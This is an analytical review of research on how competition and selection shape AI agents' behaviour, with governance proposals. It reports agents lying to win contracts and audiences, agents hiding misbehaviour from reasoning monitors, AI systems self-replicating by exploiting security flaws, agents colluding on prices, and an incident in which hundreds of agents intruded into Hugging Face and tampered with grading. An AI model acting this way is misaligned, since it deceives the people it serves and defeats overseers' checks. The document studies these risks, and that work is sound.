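In *Evolving Deception*, two agents bid against each other for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between them based only on their public statements. A second copy of GPT-4o sees the private profiles and counts the deceptive claims. After a session, the agent reflects on what happened and may rewrite its own instructions once.

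The experiment covered six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When the instructions did not mention deception, the average win rate rose from 6% before the revision to 37% after it. GPT-5's win rate rose most, from 6% to 48%. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose from 88% to 94% on average, and the share of turns containing deception rose from 48% to 63%.

Deception was common before any adaptation, and the revision made it somewhat more frequent. That increase alone looks too small to explain a sixfold rise in wins. The falsehoods may have become more convincing, as the researchers argue, or the agents may have learned to write better bids in other ways.

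The researchers also guided some agents towards honesty when they revised their instructions. Gemini then won every contract, but about 40% of turns still contained deception. Gemini and Kimi, another of the six models, also made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. The researchers interpret this increase as greater rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. By that definition, the guided agents lied in fewer turns but told more lies in total, so their success is weak evidence that honesty helps agents win contracts.

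Guidance towards deception transferred better to new tasks than guidance towards honesty. Gemini and Qwen agents that had revised their strategy under that guidance in one scenario won every contract in nine others. Qwen agents guided towards honesty won 67%, far more than the 11% to 22% that agents won without any revision.

*Evolving Deception* describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment could not show this. Testing stability would require introducing a few honest bidders into a deceptive population and checking whether they spread. In the experiment, each agent changed on its own, and no agent replaced another. The arena also lacks the main penalties for lying, since the client cannot check a claim, see the finished work or refuse to hire the same bidder again.

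### Training to win an audience

Training can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different personalities, who each chose between the two. One method trained the model on the messages the majority preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

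After training with text feedback, Llama won 56% of comparisons against its untrained version in sales, 55% in elections and 52% on social media. Qwen won 51%, 53% and 58%, respectively. A separate GPT-4o model then checked the messages for harmful content, and the table gives the percentage in which it found some.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
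| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model praised a watch case's soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The untrained model did not mention the material.

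The link between competitive success and deception was less consistent than the study's best-known figures suggest. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% increase in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain came from training on preferred messages alone, while the increase in deception came from training with text feedback. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen. Llama's social media disinformation fell while its popularity rose, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales.

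These exceptions show that winning and deceiving did not always go together. El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones, so they cannot tell how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences and how much came from further training on the model's own writing. Training on randomly chosen messages would have provided a neutral condition like the one in the arithmetic market.

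### Evidence across the five experiments

The evidence on deception comes from experiments on self-revision and training, both of which made models more deceptive in most cases when the judge could not check the facts. Neither experiment shows deceptive agents displacing honest ones. The arithmetic market suggests how that could happen without anyone intending it, if agents that make false claims also tend to be more persuasive, but nobody has yet tested this.

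In these experiments, selection favoured cooperation in some cases and selfishness in others. It sometimes spread generous strategies in populations of twelve agents that shared information about past behaviour, and it spread selfish instructions in anonymous groups of 64. The direction depended on the model and the setting, as evolutionary game theory would predict.

None of the five experiments measured aggression or spite. The closest evidence comes from *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), in which small models had to earn enough energy to stay active. In one variant, agents could sabotage others using little energy, but they rarely did so, even when instructed to maximise their own energy. However, the simulation did not copy surviving agents, so sabotage could not spread. The five experiments also did not compare selection on relative performance with selection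 on absolute performance, which would be the most direct test of Hammond and colleagues' hypothesis.

El and Zou's experiment is the closest to commercial practice, because developers already train models on people's preferences. It is also the only one of the five to test its result on human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The other four used only fixed payoffs or simulated clients. Real customers can complain, sue or switch to a competitor, and developers can withdraw an agent that misbehaves.

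## Whether people can steer the selection, and the proposed mitigations

In the experiments, researchers chose the rule for which agents survived. Developers, customers and regulators share that choice in the wider economy, and writers on AI risk disagree about how much control this gives people over the traits that spread.

### The case that competition escapes control

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because developers will build many different agents, some will do better than others, and people will keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish agents, which pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

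The main mechanism is a difference in constraints. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the same options, plus illegal ones when they are profitable. If an illegal deal would earn 10 and carries a 10% risk of a fine of 50, the expected fine is 5. The rival's agent therefore gains 5 on average, and the rival can use the profit to expand.

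Competition also weakens oversight. In a scenario Hendrycks presents as speculative, people check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months without errors because checking slows them down. They give the agent vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AIs develop the next generation of AIs, and people lose influence over the traits of new AIs as well. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful rivals outcompete it.

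### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and it has produced many obedient animals because breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept those dogs from mating. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and they argue that today's AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Blind selection would begin only if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would then be grave.

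Boudry and Friederich also deny that a competitive market amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with poor safety records. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which makes its failures harder to anticipate, and that engineers understand it less well. They reply that breeders succeeded for centuries without understanding genetics, although they did produce some poisonous potatoes.

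The comparison with aviation works best for harms that fall on the customer. A crash kills the airline's own passengers, so the airline loses business. But when a negotiating agent deceives the other side, its user may gain and recommend it to others. Boudry and Friederich also warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be lethal. Their objection is therefore stronger against Hendrycks's prediction of power-seeking AIs than against the claim of Hammond and colleagues, which requires only that people reward agents whose success depends on aggression or deception.

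### The exchange of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, continued the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but they think some current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

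One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that this is still breeding because people chose the coding tests.

Müller and colleagues also object that farmers never bred animals for intelligence, whereas developers are breeding AI for the capacity that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This answer is weak for agents with access to tools, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

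Another objection is that selection continues after release. Even if developers select for docility, platforms may select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry accepts that this could cause social harm but attributes the harm to human intentions, as with cigarettes that companies design to be addictive. Many selectors with different tastes might also produce many kinds of AI, just as breeders produced many kinds of dog. But if most selectors want higher profits, their choices may converge.

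Boudry regards apparent deception by language models mostly as imitation of human text, and notes that developers retrain models that show it. But retraining only selects against deception that developers detect. Deception would be truly Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and none of the experiments described earlier meets that standard.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) addresses this weakness. Breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem, but at a million tasks a day the agent would fail about ten times daily. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting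 security flaws. It acknowledges that evolution did not produce this ability, but argues that the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, and that precaution requires regulation now.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution does harm too, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. But Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides agree on the most drastic danger and on one measure against it, and disagree mainly about how close the danger is.

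An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how selection by people can go wrong without any self-replication. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents turned a software registry into a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that much of the activity had little to do with the tasks and was an attempt to understand, fool or tamper with the grading system. They also documented refusals and restraint among the agents. The incident shows that agents can interfere with the measurements people use to choose between them, though it does not establish how the agents acquired this behaviour.

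### Control depends on what the environment rewards

Brennan and colleagues model an agent that can take either a task action, which completes its assignment, or a conduct action, which follows a rule. In their example, the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in 20%. Within a generation, the same action is rewarded for all copies of the agent. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves a fixed number of copies, and the others leave none.

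A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the first generation that rewards conduct wipes out the whole population. The population has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving ten generations and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty.

Now suppose that a share q of the copies takes the task action and that each successful copy leaves two. The population multiplies by 2q when the environment rewards the task and by 2(1 − q) when it rewards conduct. Its long-run growth factor per generation is

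2 × q^0.8 × (1 − q)^0.2.

The population grows fastest when q = 0.8, by about 21% per generation. It does not grow when q = 0.5, and it grows by only 5% when q = 0.95. In the fastest-growing population, 68% of copies succeed on average. That is fewer than if all of them pursued the task, but the population survives.

Survival in this model does not imply good behaviour, since 80% of the copies in the fastest-growing population still take the task action whenever the environment rewards good conduct. The result also depends on every copy facing the same reward. If each copy met a different customer, and 80% of customers rewarded the task in every generation, a population that always pursued the task would grow by 60% per generation and outgrow every mixture. Occasional complaints from individual customers may therefore do little to protect good conduct. A regulator that withdraws every copy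 of an agent at once is closer to the original example.

Giving the agent a fixed penalty for misconduct does not solve the problem, because the agent will still misbehave if the task is valuable enough. Brennan and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that learns from experience which action the environment rewards. They call this socialization when people supply the rewards. If the agent starts with one imaginary success for each action and people then reward conduct in 100 cases, the probability that it chooses the task action falls to 1/102, or about 1%.

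Later training can undo this. If developers then put the agent in an environment that rewards only the task, ten cases raise the probability to 11/112, or about 10%, and 100 cases raise it to one half. After 1,000 cases of human training, reaching one half would take 1,000 task-only cases. But if the agent remembered only its latest 50 cases, 50 task-only cases would erase everything it had learned about conduct, however long its earlier training.

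An absolute prohibition would survive such training, though developers could not easily correct it if it were mistaken. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas only on small neural networks and do not claim that deployed language models work the same way. Their model still shows a weakness in the argument from domestication, because people may control every stage of selection and produce harmful agents anyway if one stage rewards only results.

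### Five research directions

Hammond and colleagues propose five directions for research on selection pressures. Work in 2025 and 2026 has produced tests, models and simulations in several of these directions, but has not shown that any of them reduces harmful selection among deployed agents.

The first direction is to evaluate agents against diverse co-players, meaning other agents with different aims and habits, including hostile ones. Developers could then reject an agent that exploits others or breaks down when others exploit it. Willis and colleagues have built such a test for simple games. They mix a model's collective and selfish strategies in different proportions, in groups of up to 256, and measure how quickly welfare falls as selfish strategies become more common. Developers can also read each strategy's code and reject dangerous ones. Gemini's collective and selfish strategies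 were the most alike in all three games, which suggests that asking Gemini to cooperate makes less difference than asking the other models. This approach can fail if an agent recognises that it is being tested, or if a developer releases the agent despite a bad result.

Environment design acts earlier, during training. Developers would reward cooperation and arrange tasks so that agents learn simple forms of it before harder ones. They could also set up honeypots, situations in which an agent appears to be unobserved and could gain by defecting. Brennan and colleagues' model supports the basic idea but shows how later training on the task alone could reverse the gains. Penalties may also teach agents to hide misbehaviour. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the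 models kept misbehaving but hid it.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that the most important research direction may be to understand how training data and methods affect cooperation. They ask, for example, whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents trained on absolute performance. The experiments described earlier did not answer this. Researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model on the same games, rewarding some for their own payoff and others for their lead over rivals, and then giving both groups unfamiliar partners. El and Zou's experiment on training for an audience also falls under this direction.

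Other studies suggest that training on one behaviour can affect many others. Pilgrim and colleagues cite 2025 work in which fine-tuning models on insecure code made them misbehave much more broadly. Such findings could help developers avoid harmful training methods, provided the effects persist through later training and developers are willing to give up any commercial advantage those methods bring.

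Evolutionary game theory addresses selection after release, when users adopt successful agents and abandon others. It could show which rewards would let cooperative agents spread and how common those agents must be at the start. A recent model by Brennan and colleagues depends on shared rewards, which shows how easily changing an assumption can reverse a prediction. To apply such models to real markets, researchers would need to measure how customers switch between agents, including the intensity of selection. Hammond and colleagues also want to know which parts of the theory need to change for artificial agents.

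Simulation can test these predictions on language models before anyone relies on them. This direction has made the most visible progress, with the donor game, the arithmetic market and the population of 512 users. Simulations can also reveal harms other than selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Yingtao Tian in which a language model wrote strategic guidance for two competing agents, which then used it to coordinate their prices. But a simulation's accuracy depends on how well it models the customers. Willis and colleagues present their results as a guide to where selection leads, and don't predict how soon real users would get there.

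### Cooperative dispositions

Developers could also try to give agents traits that favour cooperation. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments with simple learning agents in which concern for future rewards or aversion to unequal outcomes improved cooperation in social dilemmas. For language models, they suggest changing the human data or the training process to reduce vengefulness and the fixed-pie error.

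Whether such a trait lasts depends on who benefits from it. If an agent plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier against a retaliator, and values each round at 80% of the one before, cooperating is worth 10 in total and defecting 7. At 40%, defecting is worth more, at about 3.7 compared with 3.3. Patience therefore helps the agent's own user when partners meet repeatedly, so a market could favour it without outside help.

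Developers can supply cooperative agents, but customers' choices determine whether those agents spread. An agent averse to inequality may cost its user money in a single anonymous deal, so customers might abandon it. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to work if private, self-interested firms develop the agents independently.

### Changing what users and markets reward

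The governance proposals in "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" include multi-agent evaluations, new forms of documentation, restrictions on development and deployment, and liability for harms from multi-agent systems. Liability most directly changes which agents are profitable. In the example of the illegal deal, a fine above 100 would make the less constrained agent unprofitable even if the authorities caught only one violation in ten. With a fine of 50, they would have to catch more than one in five.

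Liability is harder to apply when several agents cause a harm together. Hammond and colleagues describe the law on accountability for AI agents as underdeveloped and call for research on who should be liable when no single system is responsible. Evaluations can provide evidence for liability claims and help customers who want a safer agent, but they do little to sway customers who profit from a harmful one.

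*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes documentation aimed at selection itself. Regulators would check whether a system can create new instances, pass on prompts or memories, vary them, face selection, and act on its environment. Developers of high-impact agents would have to record each version's ancestry and be able to revoke that version. They could not release agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

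These limits are aimed mostly at agents that escape human control. The arithmetic market would satisfy them because researchers made every copy, yet selection there still made agents less accurate. Ancestry records would help investigators trace how such a trait spread, but they would give customers no new reason to reject agents that have it. Rana and Singh report no trial of their proposal.

Müller and colleagues want stricter control. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that the reproduction of AI systems remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". This would be hard to enforce for models that anyone can download and modify. Even with central control, the people in charge would still have to decide what to select for.

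Pilgrim and colleagues suggest an experiment relevant to that choice, in which a market charges for both errors and tokens. In their published averages, agents from the token market used 160 tokens and gave wrong answers 90% of the time, while those from the market with fines used 443 tokens and gave wrong answers 6% of the time. At a price of 1 per token, the careful agents would have lower costs only if the fine for each error exceeded about 337. With a smaller fine, the market would still favour the agents that made more errors.
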